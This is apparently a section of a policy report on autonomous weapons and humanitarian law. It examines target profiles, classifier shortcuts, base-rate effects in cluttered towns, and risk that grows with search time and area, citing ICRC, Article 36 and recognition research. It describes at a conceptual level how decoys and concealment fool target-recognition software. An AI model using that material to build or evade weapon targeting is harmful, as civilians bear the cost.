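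*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) reports on a workshop in Stockholm where 27 legal experts discussed this limit. The experts accepted that the law lets people use autonomous functions to inform and carry out some of their judgements. They also gave reasons why such reliance must have limits, including that some rules require judgements in context that nobody can translate into technical indicators, but they did not agree where the limits lie.

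The workshop report also describes a dispute over how specific a profile must be. Attackers must direct an attack at a "specific military objective". Some lawyers think a class of targets, such as all tanks of one type, can satisfy this. Others think that for an autonomous weapon, the phrase must mean one particular target. If the second group is right, a class profile would not be sufficient even with a flawless sensor.

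Designers might try to solve the problem of status by adding signs of protection to the profile. The weapon would attack a vehicle with a certain heat pattern unless it also detected, say, a red cross. Article 36 doubts that this would protect civilians much. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are harder to see in some conditions. The law also presumes that something is civilian when there is doubt, while such a weapon would attack unless civilians carried a sign it could detect. And if fighters learned that a red cross stops the weapon, they might misuse the emblem.

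An added exclusion can spare an ambulance and does little harm if the commander would have launched the weapon anyway. Article 36 worries more that commanders would trust the exclusion and use the weapon in places where they would otherwise have held back. It therefore suggests that commanders should not count on such features when they estimate civilian harm. It objects less to a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because that setting has few kinds of protected object and the crew can identify them.

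### Profiles of people

People are the hardest targets to describe in a profile. Weight, heat and shape can show that a target is a person, but not that the person is a fighter. Article 36 argues that a weapon that attacks people as such could be lawful, if at all, only where its users have effectively kept civilians out of the area for as long as the weapon is active. Anywhere else, its designers would need a sign that distinguishes fighters from civilians, most obviously weapons, clothing or behaviour.

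Carrying a rifle is poor evidence that someone is a lawful target. Hunters, farmers and guards carry rifles, and a weapon's software may also mistake a long tool for one. The ICRC describes a more difficult case, in which a civilian steals weapons from a military base during a war. If he wants to help the other side, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and is a lawful target while he does so, but if he wants to sell the weapons for his own gain, he remains protected. His movements and the objects in his hands may be the same in both cases.

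Clothing is a more reliable way to recognise a target when both sides wear uniforms, but many armed groups do not, and some civilians wear army surplus. Military medics also wear uniforms, and the law protects them. A target profile based on uniforms would have to distinguish medics from nearby soldiers by an armband that may be dirty or out of view.

Another problem with profiles of behaviour is that someone must decide which behaviour counts. Article 36 cites the legal scholar Maya Brehm, who points out that sorting people by correlations always produces some errors and questions whether "patterns of life" can capture the relevant circumstances at all. It also recalls the suggestion, made about American drone strikes, that analysts could assume men of military age were combatants when counting casualties. Age and sex are easy to estimate from an image, but they are poor evidence of whether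 someone is fighting. If the training data contain such a bias, machine learning could build it into a profile without any designer intending it.

Even a profile that identified every soldier correctly would not be enough, because soldiers who are protected after surrendering or being badly wounded may still have the rifle and the uniform. The ICRC notes that a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical care. But an attacker also moves towards the enemy's lines, and a healthy soldier in cover also lies still. The weapon will strike unconscious soldiers unless designers make it spare anyone who is motionless, which would let other enemy soldiers avoid it by keeping still.

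Human soldiers also misjudge these signs, often while fearing for their lives. A machine has no life to lose, so it could wait longer before firing. But waiting helps only if the machine can then read the signs correctly, and in the case of the thief at the military base it probably could not. The ICRC adds that an army using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness might be conducting hostilities so as to leave no survivors, which the law forbids. These difficulties are part of the case for banning autonomous weapons that target people.

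### Targets whose readings match their status

Proxy indicators sometimes work. An object that approaches a warship at the speed and height of an anti-ship missile is very likely to be one. Missiles have no civilian use, and their legal status will not change in the seconds before they arrive. The sensor reading is therefore a good guide to whether the object is a lawful target, and the main remaining risk is mistaking an aircraft for a missile.

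Warships are also good candidates for automatic recognition, since their hulls, engines and radars differ from those of most civilian vessels. The ICRC compares a weapon that responds to the sound, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine with one meant for requisitioned trucks. It considers the first less likely to attack a merchant ship than the second is to attack civilians. A warship can still surrender, but its status as a military target is much more stable than that of a person or a bus.

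Tanks and self-propelled guns fall in between. Their proxies are usually sound, but they operate on land, among trees, buildings and civilian vehicles, where the weapon has to recognise them under changing conditions. The main question for these targets is how reliably software can recognise them, and recent experiments give some measurements.

### What happens when the scene changes

An image classifier is software that assigns a label to a picture. Developers show it many labelled pictures and adjust it until its answers match the labels. It will use whatever features of those pictures distinguish one label from another. If tanks always appear on grass and lorries always appear on tarmac, the classifier can do well by recognising the ground, which researchers call a shortcut.

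In the November 2026 preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya measured how much of a classifier's success comes from such shortcuts. The study used synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground by day or night and through cloud. Its first dataset, MSTAR, released by American defence agencies in the late 1990s, contains radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Shaya trained a modern network on images taken at 17 degrees above the horizontal and tested it on images taken at 15 degrees, almost the same view. The network identified 99.1 percent of the vehicles correctly.

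Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network on the narrow strip of ground around the edge. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The ground around each vehicle is similar in the training and test images, so the network could identify the vehicle from its surroundings. Other researchers had been warning about this dataset since 2004, and Shaya confirmed the problem persists with a modern network.

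All of MSTAR's images come from a single grass field, so it cannot be used to test how a network performs in a new place. Shaya instead used ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types, including cars, buses and trucks. Shaya trained the network on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on nearly 78,000 images from a factory, an urban area and woodland. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three training runs. Guessing would give 2.5 percent.

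| What the network saw | Other images from the training scenes | Images from the new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Vehicle only | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |

Removing the background improved the network's performance in the new scenes, because what it had learned about sandstone and soil caused errors among buildings and trees. But this recovered only 8 points, so most of the loss has other causes.

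These numbers do not translate directly into wrongful strikes. The vehicles in the second test were civilian, and the network had to name one of 40 types, while a weapon may only need to separate targets from everything else. Confusing two civilian trucks would not matter. The 96.8 percent may also overstate the network's accuracy, because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, and some probably were in both the training and test sets. Each image also contained exactly one vehicle, whose position was already known, whereas a weapon searching a town has to find the vehicle first.

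More radar data did not solve the problem. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 16.8 percent in the new scenes and relied on the background even more than the first network did. The dataset's paper, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), had also reported no good method for handling changes of scene and angle.

Changing the radar's downward viewing angle also reduced accuracy. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Shaya then simulated a library with gaps, in which 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and ten had images only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified only 9 percent of the images of those ten types and mislabelled almost 90 percent as one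 of the other 30.

### Tests on military images

Other studies have looked at military vehicles in ordinary photographs and video. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose classifier on 289 pictures of military vehicles taken from three public videos from Ukraine. The classifier correctly named the kind of vehicle, such as a truck or an armoured personnel carrier, 81 percent of the time in the first video, 45 percent in the second and 88 percent in the third. The researchers link the differences to video quality. The sample is small, and they had not tuned the classifier for the task. Still, testing it only on the first and third videos would have given no reason to expect the result in the second.

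Tuning a classifier with military images may help less in bad weather than its accuracy on clear pictures suggests. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on 18 types of military vehicle. Retraining the last layer of one classifier raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 percent. Across increasing amounts of artificial snow, the original version kept an average of 54 percent of its clear-picture accuracy, while the retrained version kept 36 percent.

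Multiplying those shares by the clear-weather scores gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 percent for the original classifier and 32 percent for the retrained version. Retraining therefore improved accuracy by 32 points in clear pictures but only about two points in snow. A buyer who saw only the clear-weather scores would expect a much larger improvement in snow.

Finding objects is harder than labelling a picture that already shows one. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors trained on civilian images against 3,316 frames of unpublished military footage from France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, with tanks and family cars counted as the same class. The best model approached 30 percent on average precision, a score that falls when a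 detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The researchers conclude that training on military images is still crucial. They tested only off-the-shelf software, and a purpose-built weapon should do better.

Recognition can also be unreliable with heat cameras. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compares detectors across several thermal datasets. On images from the InfraTec camera system, a detector trained on images from the same system scored 0.690, where 1 is perfect, while one trained on images from another system, FLIR, scored 0.459. In some sequences, an automatic contrast adjustment alone made a detector lose a drone it had been following.

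Training can fix some of these weaknesses if developers know what to prepare for. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) started with a detector trained only on images of uncamouflaged military vehicles, which did much worse on camouflaged ones. They used image-generating software to add artificial branches and netting to the training images. On real photographs, average precision then rose by 20.1 points for vehicles under foliage and 14.4 points for vehicles under netting. The gain was only 4.4 points for a special camouflage that also hides vehicles from other sensors, even after they had tuned the image generator with real examples.

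The result from Stein and colleagues is good evidence that classifiers do not always fail outside their original training scenes. But the researchers knew in advance that they would face camouflage and what it would look like. An army that trains its software for netting may still encounter smoke, rubble or a kind of civilian truck that is missing from its training images.

### Why the user cannot easily foresee these failures

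A user can work out what else will trigger a simple target profile. If a munition responds to hot engines, buses and tractors will also match, and the user can ask whether any are in the area. Article 36 warns that the user's judgement still depends on honest testing. A manufacturer that tests such a munition only on armoured vehicles should not tell commanders that it attacks only armoured vehicles.

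Learned features don't allow the same reasoning. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) observes that image-recognition systems don't understand meaning or context and so "make mistakes that a human never would". Article 36 notes that false matches in a learned profile may have no similarity that a person can see. A commander who can guess that a tractor may pass for a tank, because the two look somewhat alike, may therefore still fail to foresee what else the weapon will attack.

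Test scores are a limited guide to how a weapon will recognise targets in use. The ICRC distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular circumstance). A score of 99 percent describes reliability under the test conditions. Shaya's network achieved such a score on MSTAR, but the score did not reveal that the ground around a vehicle was almost enough to identify it.

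Alblas and colleagues point out that the range of possible images is practically unlimited, so developers must judge a classifier on a finite sample. An army that buys its software from a company may not know which images the developers used to train it. Researchers can map the image regions that influenced a classifier's answer, but someone must then inspect many of these maps by hand to find a pattern in the errors.

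The user also cannot rely on the weapon to indicate when it is unable to identify an object. A standard classifier always assigns one of the labels it was trained on, which is why Shaya's network labelled the poorly covered vehicles as other vehicles. If all the labels are military, the classifier will give a military label to a civilian vehicle that the developers never included, unless they have built in a way to reject it.

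In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy vehicles could trigger it in that place is legally making an indiscriminate attack. A commander who moves a weapon from a desert to a town therefore needs evidence about what could trigger it in the town, even if it worked well in the desert.

Shaya proposes a simple safeguard for changes of angle. The radar's angle is always known, so the system can compare it with the nearest angle in its library and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is too large. An autonomous weapon has no analyst to consult, but its designers could make it hold fire in that case. The same safeguard is harder to build for a change of scene, because no single number measures how far a street differs from the sandstone on which developers trained the weapon.

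## What changes when many look-alikes are present?

If an autonomous weapon searches an area with few targets and many look-alikes, most of the objects it strikes may be look-alikes, even if it rarely mistakes any one of them for a target. A weapon can therefore be more dangerous in a town than in a desert, even if its software recognises trucks equally well in both.

Engineers who build radars and target-recognition software use "clutter" for the signal from whatever surrounds a target, such as ground, trees, walls or rain. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) describes it as a disorganised region around the target in a radar image. Engineers measure how well a target stands out with a signal-to-clutter ratio. A common version for heat cameras divides the difference in brightness between the target and its surroundings by how much the surroundings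 vary. A truck 30 units brighter than sand that varies by 3 units has a ratio of 10. On a street where warm walls and engines vary by 15 units, the same difference gives a ratio of 2. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) uses this ratio to describe how easy a target is to detect before software processes the image.

Human control requires a wider definition of clutter, because a civilian truck can be easy to see and still be the wrong thing to strike. Clutter here means everything in the weapon's area that is not a target but produces readings the weapon must sort from targets, above all look-alikes. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) uses a similar term, "false target", for anything that could fool the recognition software, for instance because it is similar in size or shape to a target.

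Clutter weakens control in three ways. Each additional look-alike is another chance for a false match. Buildings, trees and other vehicles hide parts of an object or overlap with it in the image, making each match less reliable. In radar images, the top of a tall building can appear to lean over the ground in front of it and cover a vehicle parked there. Engineers call this layover, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists it with occlusion among the conditions that recognition software should withstand.

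The third problem is that civilians may be so close to a real target that a strike kills them even when the weapon has identified the target correctly. If a weapon correctly identifies and strikes a military truck outside a bakery, a recognition test would count the strike as a success even if it killed people in the queue.

### The same weapon in a desert and a town

To see the effect of the number of look-alikes alone, suppose a weapon searches for military trucks and matches 90 percent of those it examines. It also wrongly matches 1 percent of the civilian trucks it examines. This 1 percent is its *false-match rate*, the share of examined look-alikes that it wrongly treats as targets.

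| | Desert | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks | 20 | 2 |
| Civilian trucks | 10 | 3,000 |
| Correct matches | 18 | 1.8 |
| Wrong matches | 0.1 | 30 |
| Share of matches that are wrong | about 0.6% | about 94% |

The weapon is the same in both places, but the surroundings differ. The share of its matches that are wrong depends on how common targets are among the objects it examines, as well as on how accurately it sorts them. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. A manufacturer could truthfully tell the commander in the town that the weapon is 99 percent accurate on civilian trucks, even if many of its matches there were wrong.

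The effect is most direct for a munition with one warhead. If it examines the town's trucks in random order and attacks the first match, the chance that it hits a civilian truck is about 94 percent. Article 36 makes the general point that when a weapon strikes once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes autonomous weapons as "triggered by the environment". In this example, the mix of trucks in the town largely determines whether the weapon destroys a military or a civilian one.

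A commander therefore needs to know how many look-alikes are present, as well as how the weapon performed in tests. Some common test scores leave out false matches. According to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection*, a score that counts only the share of targets found can overestimate a detector's performance in noisy surroundings.

Better recognition would help, but the false-match rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 300,000 to bring the share of wrong matches in the town down to the desert's 0.6 percent. Demonstrating such a rate would also be difficult, because by a standard statistical rule, testers would need about 900,000 independent examples without an error to be 95 percent confident of it.

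Designers could instead make the weapon stricter about what it attacks, but it would then miss more real targets. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) analyzes this trade-off for a munition that looks for a single target and would pass about 25 look-alikes on a full search. The setting that gave the best chance of attacking the target, 54 percent, also gave a 32 percent chance of attacking a look-alike. Capping the chance of attacking a look-alike at 20 percent lowered the chance of attacking the target only to 48 percent.

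The town is a harder case. If we fit Kish and colleagues' curve to the illustrative weapon, a setting that catches only half of the military trucks reduces the wrong matches from 30 to about 3.4. But the weapon would make only one correct match, so 77 percent of its matches would still be wrong.

Kish and colleagues assume that planners can obtain the density of false targets from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle. An order of battle lists enemy forces, so it may help planners estimate the number of decoys, but it does not include civilian vehicles such as delivery vans. Planners would need a separate estimate of civilian traffic for the place and hour of the attack, and would still have to allow for look-alikes that arrive after launch.

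### How the density of look-alikes affects a search

Air force engineers studied look-alikes because a munition that attacks one can no longer be used against a real target. Jacques calculates a false-attack rate by multiplying the number of look-alikes per square kilometre by the chance that the munition attacks each one it encounters. The number of look-alikes depends on the location and the target, so he expects a much lower rate for a missile launcher in the desert than for a command van near a highway intersection. He reports that earlier analyses found this rate to be the most critical factor in the success of munitions that search wide areas.

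His formulas and those of Kish and colleagues show how quickly the risk grows. Suppose there is one target in 50 square kilometres, and the munition recognises it in 80 percent of encounters. With a false-match rate of 1 percent and one look-alike per square kilometre, the munition attacks the target in 63 percent of flights and a look-alike in 25 percent. With ten look-alikes per square kilometre, it attacks the target in 16 percent and a look-alike in 84 percent. Many towns have far more than ten trucks per square kilometre.

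The ICRC said in 2019 that it doubted autonomous weapons could comply with IHL "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". These numbers support that doubt for vehicles in towns, but not for warships in waters without merchant traffic.

### When identical weapons share their errors

The truck calculation assumes that the weapon examines each truck once. Repeated looks could increase the number of wrong matches if the weapon strikes after any single match, or reduce it if the weapon requires several matches on the same truck before striking.

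The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake about one truck does not make a mistake about the next more likely. This assumption is less realistic, because a false match usually has a cause, such as a cargo cover that resembles a military one, and the same cause affects every truck with that cover.

If errors were independent, the weapon would nearly always make between 19 and 41 wrong matches in the town. But suppose it always matches one model of delivery truck, which makes up 1 percent of the country's trucks, and never matches any other civilian truck. Its average false-match rate would still be 1 percent, but it would make 400 wrong matches in a town with a depot of 400 such trucks and none in a town without them. A commander could therefore learn very little from the average about how many wrong matches to expect in either town.

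Shared errors also weaken attempts to check one weapon with another. Suppose two weapons must both match a truck before either strikes. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly match a given civilian truck only once in 10,000 times. That leaves, on average, 0.3 wrong matches and about 1.6 correct ones, so 16 percent of matches are wrong. If the two weapons make exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing, and 94 percent of matches are still wrong.

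Some evidence supports using several munitions as a check. *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, a US Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, reports that cooperative classification significantly reduced the false-attack rate. But Jacques warns against multiplying the munitions' individual chances of success, because this assumes the targets and look-alikes are rearranged at random for each munition, when every munition actually searches among the same objects. He expects the munitions' behaviour to be highly correlated when they follow the same path in the same direction, and recommends varying their approach directions and offsetting their paths sideways.

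A new angle helps if the error came from a shadow or an awkward view, but it may not help if all the weapons have the same gap in their software. In Shaya's experiment with an incomplete library of vehicle types, accuracy on the missing types ranged from 2.7 to 13.1 percent across the runs at the largest angle gap. Most of this spread came from which types were missing, and retraining the network from a different random start changed the results little. At the same angle gap, the network identified 69 percent of the vehicles whose types were in the library, so a user who tested it only on those would not have noticed the problem.

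Developers can search for shared errors before they release the software, but this is slow. Alblas and colleagues tried to speed it up with a tool that groups test images and describes what the images in each group have in common. It picked out artificial disturbances, such as snow and blur, that they had added to pictures of dogs. With military vehicles, it grouped images by their surroundings, but its descriptions of the groups overlapped. They conclude that the method might speed up human checking but cannot yet replace it.

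### Measurements in cluttered scenes

The desert and town calculation assumes the weapon is equally accurate in both places. That is probably optimistic, since Shaya's radar network lost most of its accuracy in new scenes. The loss was similar in both settings, with the network identifying 23.9 percent of vehicles at the factory and 22.2 percent in the urban area.

Clutter does not explain the whole drop. The network identified 90.8 percent of the remaining images when Shaya trained it on a random selection that included the cluttered scenes. Familiarity with those scenes inflated this result, since the network still scored 63.3 percent with the vehicle blanked out. Training software on images of the town where an army will use it might therefore help a great deal, but the army would need many labelled images of a place the enemy may hold.

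The size of an object in the image also matters. In August 2026, Liezenga and colleagues reported that no detector reached 10 percent on a strict version of average precision for small objects in aerial footage. Small objects were those that cover no more area than a square of 32 by 32 pixels. For large objects, which cover more than nine times that area, the best score across all the footage was 58.9 percent. The strict version also penalises a detector for drawing an inexact box around an object, such as one that leaves out a tank's gun barrel, so the low scores do not mean that it missed nine objects in ten. All the aerial footage came from a single site in France.

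Errors also concentrate on objects that resemble each other. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) trained software on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types. The software identified 87.9 percent of the test images correctly, including 99 percent of those of a bulldozer, but it mistook 20.4 percent of the T-72 tanks for T-62s. This confusion would not matter to a commander who may attack both kinds of tank, and Jacques does not count it as a false attack, but it would matter if one of the two look-alikes were civilian. Even if software mistook only 1 percent of all civilian trucks for army trucks, the rate could be much higher for the few models that most resemble the army's.

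In 2025, Van Woerden and colleagues tested how well software recognises partly hidden vehicles by covering photographs with grey patterns. One classifier identified 81 percent of the uncovered vehicles. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when six vertical bars, which imitate vegetation or other regular obstacles, hid about 80 percent of the picture. It fell by 60.2 points when thin streaks that imitate rain covered the same share. Software can therefore recognise a largely hidden vehicle if the visible pieces are big enough, at least when the obstacles are artificial and every picture contains a military vehicle.

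None of these four experiments measured the false-match rate a commander would need. Shaya's cluttered scenes contained only civilian vehicles, Liezenga and colleagues counted civilian and military vehicles as one class, and the other two tested only military vehicles. The 1 percent in the calculation is therefore an assumption. Published recognition results do not show whether a real weapon in a real town would do better or worse.

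### Decoys and concealment

An enemy who knows a weapon's target profile can add decoys that match it, such as an inflatable tank with a heater inside or a transmitter that copies a radar's pulses. If the enemy adds 50 decoys to the desert in the earlier calculation and the weapon matches 90 percent of them, it makes 45 matches with decoys and 18 with real trucks. About 71 percent of its matches are then wrong, though almost none are civilian.

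Destroying a decoy truck in an empty desert wastes a munition but harms nobody. In a town, the same strike could kill people for little or no military advantage. A commander who expects many decoys should therefore anticipate less advantage from each match when judging proportionality. If nobody looks at the object before the strike, the commander has to lower the estimate for all the matches together.

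More kinds of sensor data may expose some decoys. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) presents a dataset of 3,726 samples that combine heat, several bands of the spectrum and polarisation (the orientation of light waves). The dataset labels metal and plastic tanks as separate classes, so software could learn to tell them apart by material when their shapes are the same. But the enemy may switch to metal decoys, or park a wrecked tank where the weapon will find it.

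Unlike decoys, which add false matches, concealment reduces the number of correct ones. Stein and colleagues found that camouflage can hide the details that distinguish similar vehicles, even in close-up pictures where the vehicle is plainly visible. Troops can also park their trucks among civilian ones or inside barns. If concealment lowers the share of military trucks in the town that the weapon matches from 90 to 30 percent, the weapon makes an average of 0.6 correct matches and still 30 wrong ones, so 98 percent of its matches are wrong. If a user loosens the profile to find the hidden trucks, the weapon will probably match more civilian trucks too.

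The law allows decoys and camouflage as ruses of war. It forbids fighters to pretend to be civilians to kill or capture an enemy, or to use civilians as shields. It also requires them to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas as far as feasible. The attacker's duties to civilians remain even if the enemy breaks these rules. An army that plans to use autonomous weapons in towns therefore has to expect an enemy who increases the clutter on purpose.

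### Would people make fewer mistakes?

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that the base-rate effect applies to people too. A soldier who misidentifies 1 percent of civilian trucks would also make 30 mistakes in the town. Soldiers make some errors because they are tired, frightened or overloaded, conditions that do not affect software. If a machine made fewer errors in the same place, requiring a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths.

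The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 is strong evidence that people can fail badly in clutter. The Airbus A300 was flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai on 3 July 1988 when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at it over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The United States said the cruiser's crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter, but Iran disputed that the attack was a mistake.

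The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, less than three months after American and Iranian forces had fought a naval battle in the Gulf. The airliner had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used, and it was flying towards the ship. The ship's crew radioed warnings and got no answer. People in the control room reported that the aircraft was descending as if to attack, although the ship's own system had recorded it climbing. The captain had only minutes to decide, and he ordered the crew to fire.

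Whether two things are look-alikes depends on the sensor. An Airbus does not look much like a fighter to the eye, but the crew were judging a contact on a display by its course, height, speed and radio signals. A single look-alike was enough for a misidentification here. The gunboats added another kind of clutter by taking up the crew's attention and making an air attack seem more plausible. Commercial flights regularly crossed the strait, so the crew had reason to require strong evidence before treating a contact as a fighter.

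What a machine would have done is less certain. Software that used the recorded altitude would have avoided the error about the descent. But a target profile that covered any aircraft approaching from that airport and ignoring warnings would still have matched the airliner. Machine classification has contributed to similar errors, as when Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

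One disaster also cannot show how often people make such mistakes, because that depends on how many airliners American crews tracked in the Gulf and left alone. The captain of the *Sides*, an American frigate nearby, later said that he had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. His judgement did not save the airliner, but it shows that two crews can assess the same contact differently, whereas two copies of the same software will normally classify the same readings the same way. People can also share errors, for example when they receive the same faulty briefing.

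A fair comparison would give soldiers and software the same scenes, with the same look-alikes and time limits, and count both missed targets and false matches. Shaya and Liezenga and colleagues tested only software, so the software's low scores do not show that people would have done better. The comparison should also consider how often each would be used. If a machine has half the soldiers' false-match rate but examines ten times as many civilian trucks, it will make five times as many false matches.

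Besides using an autonomous weapon or an unaided soldier, an army could have a person check each of the recognition software's matches before a strike. Suppose a reviewer in the town accepts every correct match and rejects nine in ten of the wrong ones. Wrong matches would fall from 30 to 3, but with only 1.8 correct matches, more than 60 percent of the approved strikes would still hit civilian trucks. In such a place, the commander would need much better information about the trucks or a different way to attack.

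## What do longer operation and wider areas change?

An autonomous weapon that runs for longer acts on older information, and one that covers more ground acts in places its user has examined less closely. The earlier calculation for the town counted the trucks at a single moment, but trucks come and go. A user who knew exactly what was in the area at launch may therefore know little about it a few hours later.

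### How the user's knowledge ages

Suppose a commander wants to destroy military trucks near a crossroads outside a town. At six in the morning, a drone films the area and shows three of them and no civilian vehicles. The commander judges that an attack would be lawful and launches a munition that is allowed to search for trucks until noon. By eight, farmers are driving to market and one of the military trucks has left. The munition is still searching, but the commander's judgement was based on what the drone filmed at six.

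Parts of that picture go out of date at different speeds. New look-alikes may enter the area within minutes, while a truck full of ammunition keeps its military value until the battle it is supplying ends. A target's status and surroundings can also change, as with the bus and the mobile radar described earlier.

The user's knowledge of an area starts to go out of date when someone last looks at it, which may be well before launch. If the latest footage is three hours old at launch and the munition takes an hour to arrive, the user's knowledge is four hours old when a ten-minute search begins. Article 36 separates a weapon's search time from its flight time because the user may allow it to attack during only part of the flight. A shorter search leaves less time for wrong matches, but it does not make the information more recent.

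The ICRC says the law requires attackers to collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and that instructions issued in advance are not a sufficient precaution by themselves. Attackers must also allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. The commander at the crossroads can foresee the farmers if it is market day, so a six-hour-old judgement is not unlawful just because of its age. It is much harder to foresee when a family will flee down that road from fighting in the next valley.

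Moral judgements can also become outdated while a weapon is operating. A commander may decide to spare someone they could lawfully attack, out of mercy or because the attack would no longer achieve anything. Boulanin and colleagues point out that an autonomous weapon removes this choice unless a supervisor has the time and means to override the weapon. If the two sides agree on a local truce at nine, the munition over the crossroads will still be searching for trucks at ten unless someone can stop it.

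Soldiers on a six-hour patrol also rely on a briefing that becomes less current. But they can see that the road has filled with farmers and reconsider, while a weapon with a fixed target profile keeps searching for the same sensor readings.

### Less of a wide area is known to begin with

Suppose the drone has time to examine only 2 square kilometres closely. If the commander confines the munition to that area, someone has looked closely at all the ground it will search. If the commander lets it search 20 square kilometres, nobody has looked closely at nine-tenths of that ground.

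Suppose also that each of the other 18 square kilometres contains ten civilian trucks, and that the munition wrongly matches 1 percent of the civilian trucks it examines, as in the town. Even if it could search the whole area before anything moved, it would make 1.8 wrong matches on average among these 180 trucks, and the chance of at least one would be more than 80 percent. A satellite image could cover all 20 square kilometres at once, but it would probably show less detail, and it would become outdated while staff examined it.

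A wide area is also more likely to include different kinds of places. The ground around the crossroads may all be farmland, while 20 square kilometres may include a village, a fuel station and a clinic. A commander who knows only the average number of trucks per square kilometre could badly misjudge the risk if most of the trucks are in one yard.

Narrowing the area helps only if someone examines the smaller area. Article 36 notes that limits on space and time do not provide information by themselves. A commander who confines a weapon to a small area that nobody has examined still doesn't know what is there.

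### A model of arriving trucks

A simple model shows how quickly new arrivals add up. Suppose the user has checked the whole area and it contains no civilian trucks at launch. Civilian trucks then arrive at a steady rate of 5 per square kilometre per hour. The weapon examines each one once and wrongly matches 1 percent of them. The average number of wrong matches is

expected wrong matches = 0.01 × 5 × area × hours = 0.05 × area × hours.

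If the trucks arrive independently of each other, the number of wrong matches follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often independent events occur in a given period. The chance of no wrong match is then exp(−expected wrong matches), so

chance of at least one = 1 − exp(−0.05 × area × hours).

| Area searched | Duration | Expected wrong matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
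| 2 square kilometres | 30 minutes | 0.05 | about 5% |
| 20 square kilometres | 30 minutes | 0.5 | about 39% |
| 2 square kilometres | 6 hours | 0.6 | about 45% |
| 20 square kilometres | 6 hours | 6 | about 99.8% |

The largest mission covers 10 times the area of the smallest and lasts 12 times as long, so its expected number of wrong matches is 120 times as high. The chance of at least one wrong match (last column) matters most for a munition with one warhead, which can make only one wrong strike, while the expected number matters more for a weapon that can strike repeatedly. Extending the largest mission from six hours to twelve would hardly change the chance of at least one wrong match, but it would double the expected number from 6 to 12.

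The model can also include the delay between the last observation of the area and the search. If that delay is three hours, the search of the 2 square kilometres takes half an hour, and the trucks that arrived during the delay are still there, the chance of at least one wrong match is about 30 percent instead of 5 percent.

Some of the model's simplifications exaggerate the risk. One is that arrivals are proportional to area, which is reasonable for trucks that set out from yards inside the area. Trucks from outside have to cross the area's edge, which is only about 3.2 times as long for an area of the same shape that is ten times as large. If all the trucks came from outside, about 32 an hour would enter the larger area instead of 100. The largest mission would then make 1.9 wrong matches on average, though the chance of at least one would still be about 85 percent.

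The model also assumes that the weapon examines every truck, but one munition cannot watch 20 square kilometres at once. If it passes over each place once an hour and each truck stays for ten minutes, it will examine about one truck in six. The expected number of wrong matches on the largest mission then falls from 6 to 1, and the chance of at least one wrong match falls to about 63 percent.

The model leaves out other sources of risk. The weapon may look repeatedly at trucks that stay in the area, and the attack can change the traffic. After a first strike, ambulances and relatives may drive towards the smoke while other people flee, so more vehicles may be on the road while the weapon is still searching. The false-match rate may also rise, for example if the midday sun heats metal roofs until they resemble warm engines.

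Trucks may also arrive in convoys. If each convoy has ten identical trucks and the weapon matches either all of them or none, the largest mission still averages 6 wrong matches, but the chance of at least one wrong match falls to about 45 percent. The commander would complete more missions without an error, but each error would involve ten trucks.

### When a weapon is still searching

If a munition with one warhead is still in the air after five hours, it has not found a target. This suggests there may be no target to find, so a match it reports then is less likely to be correct than one reported at the start.

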